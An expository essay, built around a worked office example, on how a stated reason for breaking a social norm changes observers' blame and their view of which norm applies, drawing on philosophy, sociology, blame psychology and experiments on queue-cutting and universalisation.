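# Explaining a norm violation: how stated context changes the judgement of others

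## Norms, deviations, sanctions and reasons: the terms and an example

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share, expect one another to meet, and enforce through approval or disapproval. People who break a norm often explain why, saying for example that the train was late or the baby was ill. Philosophers and sociologists have written about these explanations since the mid-twentieth century, and psychologists and computer scientists now study them with experiments and simulations. They all want to know how an explanation affects the people who hear it. Listeners may punish less, come to approve of the act, or conclude that a different norm applied all along.

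Alice is in a meeting when her phone rings, and she answers it. Her colleagues scowl. She says that her sick father was calling, and they stop scowling. Her explanation changes what her colleagues know about the interruption, but not the interruption itself. The example is lightly adapted from *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, by Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, who design software agents that decide on a user's behalf whether to let a phone ring.

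Alice's answering the phone is a deviation, an action that does not comply with a norm that appears to apply. Calling it a deviation does not settle whether she did wrong, and she and her colleagues may disagree about that. Alice is the actor and her colleagues are the observers. Their scowl is a sanction, a reaction to someone's compliance or deviation. Sanctions can also be positive, even after a deviation. Ajmeri and colleagues describe a man who hesitantly takes a call from his heavily pregnant wife during a lab meeting and gets friendly remarks from his coworkers.

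Context means the circumstances of the action. Everyone in the room can see some of them, such as the hour and the people present. Only Alice knows who was on the line and that he is ill. Her explanation gives the others this part of the context.

### What makes a norm social

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an exact account of what separates a social norm from a law or a personal habit. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, builds it from people's expectations, and the full definition stands in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it on two conditions:

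- They believe that enough other people conform to R in situations of type S (empirical expectations).
- They believe that enough other people expect them to conform (normative expectations). Some members need a further belief, that those others want them to conform and may sanction them.

In Alice's office, the rule R is "do not answer your phone" and the situation S is a meeting. Alice normally lets her phone ring because she has seen her colleagues do the same and thinks they expect it of her. If she came to believe that everybody took calls, or that nobody minded, she would no longer want to ignore hers. Bicchieri calls a preference that depends on other people in this way a conditional preference. A norm can therefore exist in a group that does not currently follow it, because members may have the conditional preference but doubt that its conditions are met.

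In Bicchieri's account, moral rules differ from social norms because they can hold without expectations about others. Legal rules have formal sanctions, whereas the sanctions for breaking a social norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. Unlike conventions such as keeping to one side of the pavement, the phone norm sets a person's interest against the group's, since each person in the meeting would like to take her own calls and be spared everyone else's.

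*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) adds the case of a "regimented" norm, which nobody can break. In its example, a school puts a barrier where parents must not park. A meeting room without phone reception would likewise make the norm in Alice's office impossible to break, so nobody would have a violation to explain. Explanations apply to norms that people can break and that others enforce at their own discretion.

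Bicchieri also stresses that norms apply only to certain classes of situations. A norm of revenge usually lapses if the death was a proven accident, and a norm of returning gifts may not hold if the gift was a bribe. People can take advantage of this by staying out of the situation to which a norm applies. Bicchieri cites an ethnography of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them with a favour to repay. Other people argue over what situation they are in, and Alice's remark about her father can work in that way. The people present usually recognise a meeting from the table of colleagues and the ringing phone without conscious thought, but hearing about a sick father can lead them to see the situation differently.

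### The norm in computational form

A software agent needs the norm stated more explicitly. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh writes every norm as a relation with five elements. He proposes this form for systems that many independent parties run together, and his main case is a network of ocean instruments shared by laboratories and schools. The table lists the five elements for the meeting norm and for the norm Ajmeri and colleagues contrast with it, always answering calls from family.

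| Element | Meeting norm (a prohibition) | Family norm (a commitment) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: the party whom the norm binds | Alice | Alice |
| Object: the party to whom she owes it | the others in the meeting | her father |
| Antecedent: the condition that brings it into force | a meeting is under way and her phone rings | a family member calls |
| Consequent: the act in question | she answers | she answers |
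| Context: the organisation within which the norm arises | her team | her family |

In the last row, "context" has Singh's meaning, the organisation that stands behind the norm. Ajmeri and colleagues use his five elements but define context in the ordinary sense, as the circumstances in which an agent acts. Alice reveals her context in this ordinary sense.

Under Singh's rules, the subject violates a prohibition if its antecedent and consequent are both true, and violates a commitment if the antecedent is true and the consequent false. When Alice's father rings during the meeting, the antecedents of both the meeting norm and the family norm are true, so she will violate one of them whatever she does. Answering breaks the meeting norm, and letting the phone ring breaks the family norm.

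With an exception for urgent calls, the antecedent of the meeting norm becomes "a meeting is under way, her phone rings and the call is not urgent". An urgent call from her father makes this antecedent false. Under Singh's rules, a prohibition with a false antecedent is neither violated nor satisfied, whatever the subject does, so Alice can answer without breaking it. The same act is no longer a violation because of a fact that her colleagues could not see until she mentioned it.

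Singh uses "sanction" only for punishment and treats it as a further norm, whose antecedent is the violation of the prohibition and whose consequent is the penalty, here the scowl. If the exception holds, there was no violation and so no ground for scowling. But observers sometimes drop the penalty even though there was a violation. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a harmful algae bloom, and she is absolved in the sanctioning process because the breach was necessary to protect public health. The five elements do not settle whether Alice's meeting involved no violation or a violation that went unpunished, and the older literature on excuses is more helpful on that question.

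### Excuses, justifications and repair

In "A Plea for Excuses", the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) distinguishes two defences against an accusation, a distinction sociologists later adopted. A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad. A person who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility, or any. In Austin's example, someone has dropped a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification (the crash presumably prevented a quarrel), while "there was a wasp" is an excuse. In both defences, Austin observes, the accused insists on a fuller description of the event in its context.

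Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, brought the distinction into sociology. They define an account as a statement made to explain "unanticipated or untoward behavior", and keep the word "explanation" for cases where nothing untoward has happened. In its wider and more usual sense, an explanation is any reason or context that a person states for a deviation, whether or not anyone accepts it. A soldier who says that the enemies he killed deserved it is giving a justification, while one who says that killing is wrong but he had his orders is giving an excuse. A person who justifies an act, as they describe it, accepts the general norm against it but claims that this occasion allowed or even required it.

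Alice could have offered an excuse, such as "I shouldn't have picked up, but I saw his number and panicked," or a justification, such as "My father is ill and might have needed an ambulance, so answering was right."

Alice's explanation, that her sick father was calling, could be a justification or an excuse. Scott and Lyman list an "appeal to loyalties" among the justifications, for a speaker who holds that the act was right because it served someone to whom she owes allegiance or affection. In a footnote, they allow that the same appeal is an excuse if the speaker grants that the act was wrong and attributes it to the other person's hold over her. Alice did not say whether she thought her act was wrong, so her colleagues have to decide which she meant. They would stop scowling on either reading, so the end of the scowling does not reveal which one they chose. Likewise, an experiment that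 measures only how much people punish cannot show whether they took an explanation as a justification or an excuse.

Alice might have tried many other excuses and justifications from Scott and Lyman's lists of subtypes, which they call provisional. Excuses include accident (she pressed the wrong button) and "defeasibility", a plea that the person lacked knowledge or free will (she did not know that the meeting had begun). Justifications include denial of injury (nobody missed anything) and condemnation of the condemners (the manager took two calls last week).

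Scott and Lyman argue that whether listeners accept an account depends on what "everybody knows" in their circle. Relatives, for instance, accept excuses that strangers would refuse. The reason must also be in proportion to the offence. Carelessness may excuse the drowning of a pet turtle but will hardly excuse that of a baby. Pleas of accident work because accidents are rare, so a person who blames the traffic every morning loses credibility. Other accounts, such as "family problems", can explain almost anything, from low spirits to heavy drinking. Because nobody can claim not to understand "family problems", listeners tend to stop asking questions, whether or not the speaker believes what she says. Alice's reason is uncomfortably close to this kind of account. Scott and Lyman support these claims with ethnographies and interviews rather than experiments, so their claims about which accounts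 succeed are best read as hypotheses.

Erving Goffman, another sociologist, describes "remedial work" in *Relations in Public* (1971). This work changes the meaning that others would otherwise give to an act, so that what looked offensive becomes acceptable. *Erving Goffman's Remedial Strategies* (2007) lists his three devices for doing this: accounts, apologies and requests. Goffman's accounts include flat denials, such as "that wasn't my phone", which deny the deviation itself rather than excuse or justify it. An apology need not contain a reason ("I'm sorry, I shouldn't have done that"). Alice could have made a request before the meeting began: "My father is in hospital, so would you mind if I kept my phone on?" Goffman also held, as Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) report, that apologies are or should be proportional to the offence. A mumbled "sorry" might be enough for a ringtone but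 not for ten minutes of conversation. In everyday speech people combine the apology and the reason, which makes it hard to tell which of them calmed the listeners.

Someone other than the offender can also supply the explanation. Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017), in *Cooperative Accounts*, object to the view that one party offers a reason and the other judges it. They describe game wardens in Virginia who stopped a hunter with an untagged deer. One warden told him that he had to "remember" to tag his deer first thing. The hunter took up the excuse at once, saying that he had been thinking about getting the meat out of the heat and had forgotten the tag. The warden let him keep the deer but still gave him a citation. So an observer can supply the excuse, stay friendly and still impose a penalty. The wardens said that they talked like this mainly to save time and to stay safe among armed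 men, so a sympathetic remark is weak evidence of a milder judgement.

### Why people explain at all

The most obvious reason to explain a deviation is to avoid a sanction. Ajmeri and colleagues build their agents around this motive, noting that revealed context may soften a deviation and avert a negative reaction. But people also explain themselves to strangers they will never meet again, and explain lapses that nobody would have punished. Cody and Dunn, in *Accounts*, describe the speaker's hope that others will accept the explanation and not think less of the speaker, and they note that people often volunteer an account before anyone asks. Buttny (1987), in *Sequence and practical reasoning in accounts episodes*, describes the aim as repairing or modifying the negative meanings that an event might otherwise carry. Alice has her standing to protect as well as her comfort during the next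 half hour, because colleagues who think she doesn't care about meetings may remember that long after the scowl.

An explanation also lets Alice show that she still respects the norm. On Bicchieri's account, some people conform because they regard the expectations of others as legitimate, with no thought of punishment. Such a person owes her colleagues an explanation when she fails to meet their expectations. Both of Austin's defences can show respect for the norm, since an excuse concedes that the act was wrong, and a justification of the kind that Scott and Lyman describe leaves the general rule in place. If Alice had picked up the phone and said nothing, her colleagues might reasonably have concluded that she did not think the rule applied to her, or that it was no longer in force.

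Finally, Alice may want to tell her colleagues something they could not see. If they know that her father is ill, they can decide how to treat the next call, and perhaps what they would do in her place. The explanation has to be true to inform them, whereas a false one would avert a scowl just as well if they believed it. The drawback is that Alice has now told a room full of colleagues about her father's health.

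The literature offers four competing views of what Alice's sentence accomplished. According to theories of blame, her colleagues stopped scowling because they now judged her less at fault than they had thought, though she had still broken the norm. On a rival view, they learned that a family norm or an exception for urgent calls applied, so they had little or nothing to forgive. Those who ask for a public test hold that her reason counts only if the people affected could accept it when she states it openly, however sincere she is. Sceptics reply that anyone can claim to have a sick father, and that a team that accepts the claim every time will soon have no norm about phones.

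## View one: an explanation changes how the person is judged

On this view, Alice's explanation changed what her colleagues thought of her. Before she gave it, they thought she didn't care enough to ignore a call. Afterwards, they saw her as a worried daughter. They still believed that people should not answer phones in meetings.

The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, give this view its most detailed form. They distinguish blame, which is about a person, from the judgement that something bad has happened or that an act was wrong. People expect anyone who expresses blame to have grounds for it, which Malle and colleagues call warrant. Someone may say that an act is just wrong without being able to say why, but listeners will not accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." The grounds concern what the person caused, intended and could have foreseen,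 and explanations are usually about the same things. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the theory, adds that blaming can harm the critic and the community as well as the offender, so communities set standards of evidence for it.

### The path model, with Alice on each branch

In Malle and colleagues' path model of blame, an observer first notices an event that violates a norm, then considers whether a person caused it. If not, the observer may be annoyed but has no one to blame. If so, the observer judges whether that person acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer considers the person's reasons, and blame ranges from minimal to maximal depending on how well they justify the act. For an unintentional act, the observer blames the person only if they think she had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to, meaning that she could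 have foreseen it and physically stopped it.

Alice could try to change the answer at any of these points.

| What the observers consider | What Alice might say | What happens to the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything violate a norm? | "The meeting hadn't started yet." | None arises, if they agree |
| Did she cause it? | "That was Tom's phone." | It passes to Tom |
| Did she do it intentionally? | "I was trying to silence it and hit the wrong button." | It now depends on whether she should and could have prevented the mistake |
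| If intentional: what were her reasons? | "My father is ill and might have needed an ambulance." | It falls as far as they accept the reason (a justification) |
| If unintentional: did she have to prevent it? | "I'm on call today, so I have to leave my phone on." | It falls if her role really exempts her (an excuse) |
| If unintentional: could she have prevented it? | "I switched it off, and it came back on by itself." | It falls if they believe that she took precautions (an excuse) |

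Saying that a violation was an accident does little by itself to change how others judge the person. If Alice says that she hit the wrong button, her colleagues can still ask why she had not switched the phone off beforehand. Malle and colleagues expect a claim of ignorance to fail for the same reason unless the speaker tried to find out, and they think denying the obligation will rarely work.

Observers can sometimes settle several steps at once. For example, "he forgot his wife's birthday" already implies that the man did not mean to and that he had a duty to remember. Alice's colleagues watched her pick up the phone, so they could already judge cause and intention. They were missing only her reason, and had presumably guessed at an unflattering one before her explanation gave them a better one.

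A reason can be a belief ("He might have needed an ambulance") or a desire ("I wanted to hear how he was"). Malle and colleagues cite some evidence that beliefs reduce blame more than desires do. A sensible belief can justify an action even if it is mistaken, so Alice is still justified if her father was ringing about the television.

The path model separates excuses from justifications slightly differently from Austin. Scott and Lyman classify a soldier's plea that he was following orders as an excuse. But the soldier killed intentionally, and Malle and colleagues group acts under duress or extreme social pressure with justifications, on the grounds that any reasonable person might have done the same. A finding about "excuses" in one literature may therefore concern what are called justifications in the other.

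Scott and Lyman noted that the more serious an offence is, the better the reason for it has to be. This suggests that the norm stays in place while the person's standing changes. If a good reason suspended the norm, it is not obvious why the seriousness of breaking it should still matter, though a defender of exceptions could reply that serious norms have narrower ones.

The other feature is that an explanation excuses less each time it is used. Malle and colleagues argue that people blame a repeat offender more because they expect him to have dealt with whatever reduced the blame the first time. Alice's colleagues may excuse one call because of her father, but by the third week they will expect her to have warned them or taken a seat by the door. If they had concluded that urgent family calls are exempt, the third call should bother them no more than the first.

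People who are criticised also act as if these are the points to contest. Malle and colleagues cite one observational study in which people put up some resistance to 95% of complaints made to their face, and another in which 65% of spouses' replies to each other's complaints were denials or justifications.

### What people ask, and how they revise

Guglielmo and Malle tested whether observers look for information in the order the path model predicts. In one version of the experiment, participants read about norm violations and could ask anything they liked to work out who or what was to blame. When they knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked about its cause. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and if it was, they asked about the person's reasons. In another version, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and participants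 were quickest and most likely to accept the kind that came next in the model. The pattern held when they had only two seconds to decide.

The results were less clear for unintentional events. Participants often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and other people who might have been involved.

Monroe and Malle tested how people revise blame when an apparent accident turns out to be intentional. Participants heard or read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and rated Eric's blame. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it, which fits an accident, or what his reasons were, which implies that he did it on purpose. They revised their ratings more slowly when they learned his reasons, as expected if they had to go back and reconsider the act as intentional.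 They remained slower even when the experimenters gave reasons far more often than information about preventability, so surprise alone does not explain the delay.

In the experiments closest to Alice's situation, people judged an act and then learned more about it. Malle and colleagues describe four such studies, again by Monroe and Malle. Participants first rated blame for an act described with a verb that suggested whether it was intentional. They then learned whether it really was intentional, whether the person had a good or a bad reason, or whether the person could have prevented the outcome. If people want to blame, high ratings should stay high despite mitigating information, while low ratings should rise sharply after incriminating information.

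Participants lowered their blame as readily as they raised it, both overall and for each of the three kinds of information. Their revised ratings also averaged the same as those of a control group who had received all the information at once, so their initial blame did not seem to limit how far they revised their judgement. If this carries over to the office, Alice loses nothing by explaining after the scowl instead of before it.

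*A Theory of Blame* does not report how many people took part in these four studies or how many scale points their ratings moved. The studies are therefore better evidence for symmetrical revision than for the amount of blame a good explanation removes. Unlike Alice's colleagues, the participants learned the facts from the experimenters and had little reason to doubt them. Alice is the only witness to her father's illness and stands to gain if her colleagues believe her.

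Mitigating facts change some people's judgements more than others'. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, cite an experiment in which circuit judges adjusted their blame to mitigating information twice as strongly as students did. They take this as a sign that people can improve with practice. It could also mean that people without such practice give good excuses too little weight, which is close to what critics of the path model have argued.

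### Do people blame first?

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, divide theories of blame into "blame-late" theories, such as their own, in which people work out what someone intended and then blame, and "blame-early" theories, in which people blame first and then work out what the person must have intended. The most developed blame-early theory is the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model.

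Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, agrees that people consider how far someone chose an act, caused the harm and foresaw it, which he groups under personal control. But he holds that observers also make "spontaneous evaluations", rapid emotional reactions to the event and the people involved. Evidence about the act can trigger these reactions, as can the person's reputation, attractiveness or social group. In what Alicke calls blame validation, observers who react negatively exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence, or search for facts that support the blame they already feel. They then blame by default and often adjust too little for mitigating circumstances. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still maintain that validation can overwhelm people's tendencies to mitigate blame and forgive.

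Suppose Alice's manager already thinks she is unreliable. When he hears about her father, he wonders why she didn't step outside, or whether the call was really so urgent. These are fair questions, and the path model allows for them, but on Alicke's account the manager asks them because he is already annoyed. Alicke's account also allows for a kinder response, since news of a sick father could arouse sympathy before anyone has assessed it as a reason. Either theory could therefore explain why people stopped scowling.

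Alicke's best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (1992) about a speeding driver who has an accident. Participants named the driver as the primary cause more often when he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide his parents' anniversary present, even though what he meant to hide seems to have no bearing on what caused the crash.

In another set of studies, which Malle and colleagues review, a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the dead man was a burglar with a long record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, fetching some clothes for her. They justified the difference by judging the homeowner more negligent when he had shot the boyfriend. Alicke and Zell tried to isolate the effect of dislike by describing the person's character through incidents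 unrelated to the harm. Participants blamed an unpleasant man more than a pleasant one for accidentally punching a woman.

Malle and colleagues reply that people may be drawing reasonable inferences. Someone with cocaine to hide may well drive faster and pay less attention than someone with a present. The unpleasant man had been drinking and had been rude to a policeman, so participants could reasonably doubt that he had made an honest mistake. These answers are plausible but mostly untested, since the studies did not measure these inferences.

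The homeowner studies give them stronger evidence. In studies with a control group that learned nothing about the victim, participants who heard he was a boyfriend typically blamed the homeowner no more than the control group did, while those who heard he was a burglar blamed the homeowner less. A desire to blame should have increased blame in the boyfriend case, but the only reliable change was the reduction in the burglar case. The design also has a confound, because the homeowner who shot a boyfriend was wrong about what was happening and the one who shot a burglar was right. In a later experiment by Young and colleagues that kept the false belief constant, participants assigned about as much blame for a bad outcome as for a neutral one.

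A study by Nadler and McDonnell bears more directly on Alice's kind of explanation. In it, a garden shed full of oxygen tanks explodes and kills a teenager. Depending on the version, the owner had kept the tanks for his medical supply business, for illegal use on a football team he coached, or for a daughter with a lung disease. Participants blamed the coach more than the businessman and the father less, even though the death was equally accidental in each version. As Malle and colleagues point out, a mere desire to blame would not make anyone lenient towards the father, and the law too considers why a person took a risk.

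The updating studies are a stronger reply because they test what Alicke's theory predicts about mitigating facts. They count against the claim that people blame by default and are slow to stop. But a one-line story about a stranger called Eric is unlikely to provoke strong feelings, and Alicke expects judgement to be most distorted when feelings are strong. Voiklis and Malle accept that severe violations can provoke premature accusations, and that groups may deny disliked outsiders the fair treatment they demand for one another. They believe that having to defend one's blame to others limits these biases, though they say that direct tests are lacking.

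Some researchers have looked for a position in between. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replied to Malle and colleagues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly, in no fixed order. Goulette, who also tested how an agent's motives affect judgements of cause, writes in *Blame-validation* (2023) that it is unclear how far such judgements depart from rationality. Both theories allow an explanation to lower blame for someone in Alice's position by changing what observers believe about her, but Alicke would expect it to lower blame less if her colleagues already disliked her.

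### Praise, and what observers do next

The path model cannot easily explain why the man who took his pregnant wife's call during a lab meeting got friendly remarks from his coworkers. The model describes how much people blame someone, so the best possible reason can only reduce the blame to zero, and people rarely congratulate someone merely for not being at fault. Malle and colleagues even suspect that a justified violation may leave observers with "a twinge of negative evaluation", because the type of act still seems wrong.

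A defender of the view could add a second scale, on which good reasons earn praise because they reveal good character. Perhaps the coworkers liked him for caring about his wife. Malle and colleagues mention praise as another way of regulating behaviour, but they do not explain how people come to give it. Such an account would have to explain why his coworkers thought that answering was right, not just a forgivable lapse by a nice man.

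The view also doesn't explain what observers do afterwards. Suppose that Ben, who sat across the table from Alice, sees his mother's number during the next meeting and picks up, though a month ago he would have let it ring. Ben can think better of Alice without learning how he should behave himself. Malle and colleagues discuss how blame changes the offender's future conduct, but nobody blamed Ben. He may have reasoned that his colleagues forgave Alice and will forgive him too. In that case he still thinks he is breaking the norm, which is consistent with the view. But he may now believe that urgent family calls are allowed, in which case he has learned something about the norm from Alice's explanation.

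Malle and colleagues mostly set aside judgements about norms. They list "avowing one norm as overriding another" as a type of moral judgement separate from blame, and they assume that observers already have some system of norms. But when observers weigh an actor's reasons, they seem to rely on this type of judgement. Before Alice's colleagues can accept her reason, they have to think that a sick father matters more than an undisturbed meeting, and the path model does not explain how they come to think so.

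## View two: an explanation shows that another norm applies

Alice's colleagues may have changed their minds about the act itself. On this view, they scowled because they thought she had to let the phone ring. They stopped when they learned from her explanation that she was in a situation where people are allowed to answer, or even should.

Norms depend on the situation. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. For example, loud talk is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not.

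This view also accounts for two cases that the theory of blame struggled with. The man who took his pregnant wife's call in a lab meeting got friendly remarks because he had done what a husband should do, which is more than being blameless. Ben, who later took his mother's call, could learn from Alice when he may answer his phone.

### Exceptions, conflicts and purposes

Before Alice speaks, her colleagues apply a simple rule: if your phone rings during a meeting, do not answer it. There are three ways her explanation could change the rule they apply.

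| | What Alice says | The rules her colleagues then apply | Did she break one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | "It was urgent." | If a meeting is under way, your phone rings and the call is not urgent, do not answer. | No |
| Conflict | "My father is ill, and I can't ignore him." | If a meeting is under way and your phone rings, do not answer. If a relative who may need help calls, answer. If both rules apply, follow the one about relatives. | Yes, the meeting rule |
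| Purpose | "We were only waiting for the projector." | If a meeting is under way, your phone rings and answering would disturb the discussion, do not answer. | No, if there was no discussion to disturb |

The norm may have included an exception for emergencies all along. People rarely say "except in emergencies" when they ask for phones to stay off, and Alice's colleagues may not have known that her call was an emergency. Or they may never have thought about urgent calls, and add the exception only when they hear her explanation, as some simulated agents do. There is no end to such exceptions. A team that exempts urgent calls will soon have to decide whether to exempt calls from a plumber, a school or a colleague who is lost on the way to the meeting.

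When two norms conflict, both keep their original wording and the observers have to rank them. Alice and her manager could agree on every fact about the call and still disagree about whether a sick father comes before a client.

An appeal to purpose needs neither a list nor a second norm. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a park that bans vehicles to keep the place safe and quiet. Hardly anyone would read the ban literally, which might keep out wheelchairs and ambulances but let in drones, which can be just as dangerous and disruptive as vehicles. A wheelchair does not disturb the peace that the rule protects. An ambulance does, but people let it in because saving a life matters more, so the ambulance is a case of conflict. Purpose can also count against someone, as it does with the drone. If Alice had kept her phone silent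 but typed loudly to her father throughout the meeting, her colleagues might have scowled just the same.

### When people accept queue-jumping

Awad and colleagues tested how people recognise justified breaches of the rule against cutting in line, which almost everyone can state. They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in one of three lines, at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security. They then read why someone wanted to go straight to the front, and said whether it was OK. Twelve of the 25 scenarios were set at the deli, seven at the bathroom and six at the airport.

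For each case, participants also estimated how much better or worse off cutting would leave the cutter, the first, middle and last people in line, and the line as a whole. They rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in, and how likely the situation was to arise on a given day. Half gave these ratings before judging whether cutting was acceptable, and half afterwards.

An earlier version of the paper (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), also titled *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, has an appendix that lists the average answer for each scenario, apparently as the share who said no. The table below converts some of these figures to the share who said yes. Each range covers both question orders. The fractions imply about 400 respondents, so they seem to include people the main analysis excluded.

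| Who wants to go to the front | Wants the line's main service? | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar (deli) | Yes | 86–91% |
| A diner who dropped his soup spoon (deli) | No | 83–88% |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 58–60% |
| A diner who wants more tap water | No | 53–58% |
| A customer with questions about next week's catering order | No | 24–38% |
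| A customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 18–25% |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours | Yes | 18–20% |

The middle column tests the simple exception that you may go to the front if you don't want the main service, which at the deli means buying something. If everyone used that rule, nearly all participants would accept the spoon, the water and the catering questions, and nearly all would refuse the diabetic. Neither happened, and Awad and colleagues take the graded results as evidence that people use something more sophisticated than a rule with a fixed exception.

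That conclusion needs some care, because each participant could only answer yes or no, so the gradation appears only across the group. If half the participants had a firm rule that water refills are exempt and the other half had a firm rule that they are not, the result would also be about 50%. The study is evidence against a single simple rule that everyone shares, but different people could still have different simple rules.

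The worse participants thought cutting would be for the others, the less acceptable they found it. Acceptability correlated most strongly with answers to the question about everyone in that situation cutting in. Participants also judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom, which did not differ reliably from each other. The final model did not include whether the cutter had already waited once.

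The benefit to the cutter seemed to have no influence, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants thought about what others lost and not about what the cutter gained. This is hard to reconcile with how participants judged the diabetic, who differs from the sandwich customer mainly in how badly he needs to be served. The discrepancy probably arises because the test compared participants who rated the same scenario differently. Nearly everyone can see that a diabetic needs sugar, so small differences in how they rated that need may tell us little. The comparison between scenarios suggests that need matters a good deal.

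It is also unclear whether the ratings led to the judgements. A participant who dislikes queue-jumpers may first decide that the sandwich customer is in the wrong and then rate everyone behind him as worse off, much as Alicke's account of blame would predict. The order of the questions made no reliable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suspect that people had thought through the consequences before being asked about them, but the result would look the same if people had fitted their ratings to their judgements.

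Awad and colleagues turned these findings into a three-layer model called a SEP-net, for scenario, evaluation and preference. The scenario layer contains facts such as the location and the reason, the evaluation layer contains a person's estimates of the effects, and the preference layer contains the verdict. A direct link from the location to the verdict represents quick rule-following, while a path through the estimates represents deliberation. To test the model, they divided the data into fifths and trained it on four at a time, then predicted the answers in the remaining fifth from the location, the reason and each participant's own ratings. They report that it did better than most standard machine-learning methods, which suggests that the variables were well chosen. This result does not show that people reason in these steps, since other processes could produce the same answers.

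*When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which tests language models on such cases, describes a further queue study with 403 participants and a fourth location, a classroom. This study looked more closely at the purpose of a line by separating whether the cutter wanted the main service from whether he had already waited and received what he was due. In one case, a customer had waited like everyone else but received a rotten apple. He still lacked what he had waited for, so sending him to the back would make him wait twice for it.

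### What if everyone in this position did it?

The question that best predicted the queue judgements comes from earlier work on universalisation. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. This is different from imagining that everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and most people don't want to.

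In the main experiment, participants read about 20 people on holiday who fish in the same lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In one version nobody else is interested, and in the other everyone would like to use it but holds back for the sake of the fish. John's hook does no damage in either version, and the community has no rule against it. 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everyone was.

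Levine and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Let U(n) be the total welfare if n people do something, and let n<sub>i</sub> be the number who would do it if they felt free to. The probability that an observer finds the act acceptable is then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n<sub>i</sub>)) + β)).

The more welfare would fall if all the interested people acted, the lower the probability is. The parameter τ sets how strongly this difference in welfare affects the probability, and β sets which way observers lean when there is no difference.

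The result may instead arise because people who want the hook but refuse to use it give the impression that there is a norm against it. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a version in which everyone wanted the hook but all except John refused it out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and varied only whether the fish could die out. John's use of the hook was accepted by 93% of participants when the fish could not die out and by 51% when they could. The others refused the hook in both cases, so their refusal cannot account for the difference.

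Another experiment separated John's interests from everyone else's. John now ran a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits whether or not the fish survived. Participants still objected more when the fishermen wanted the oil too, so they were considering everyone who used the lake.

Not everybody reasons this way. When the experimenters asked the same people about six different levels of interest in the hook, 55% always found using it acceptable and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish would begin to suffer. These were relatively careful readers, because the results excluded the half of recruits who had failed the control questions. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern in a story about taking stones from a path. Most gave the same answer whether or not the other children wanted stones. Of the 37 who changed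 their answer, 26 did so in the direction universalisation predicts.

Under universalisation, an explanation like Alice's gives her colleagues a narrower description of the same act to generalise. Before she speaks, they can only imagine everyone answering whenever a phone rings, which would ruin the meeting. Afterwards they can imagine everyone answering when a sick parent rings, which would happen perhaps twice a year. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the description. "Everybody may use the hook" and "Everybody named John may use the hook" both fit what John did, but only the first sounds like a reason. They also observe that judging an act this way produces a candidate rule for later cases, which Ben would need for his mother's call.

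The fishing experiments don't fully match Alice's meeting, however. They concern acts that do no harm until enough people do them, whereas even one phone call interrupts a meeting. Levine and colleagues do not claim that people universalise when each act does harm on its own. Cutting in line at a deli is more like taking a call in a meeting, since every cutter delays someone, and the correlation found by Awad and colleagues suggests that people may universalise in that case too.

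On a related account, people imagine a negotiation with those affected and use the outcome, which Levine (2024) calls a "virtual bargain", to judge whether they may break the rule. In an example from Awad and colleagues, taking coffee grounds from a co-worker's desk may be acceptable if you know that she would agree, since she will probably want some of yours one day. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, treats universalisation as a way of working out what everyone in a community could agree to.

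### Overriding a norm and cancelling it

Alice's colleagues might all agree that she was right to answer but still think she had broken the norm and owed them an apology. If her explanation had shown that no norm applied, she would seem to have nothing to apologise for.

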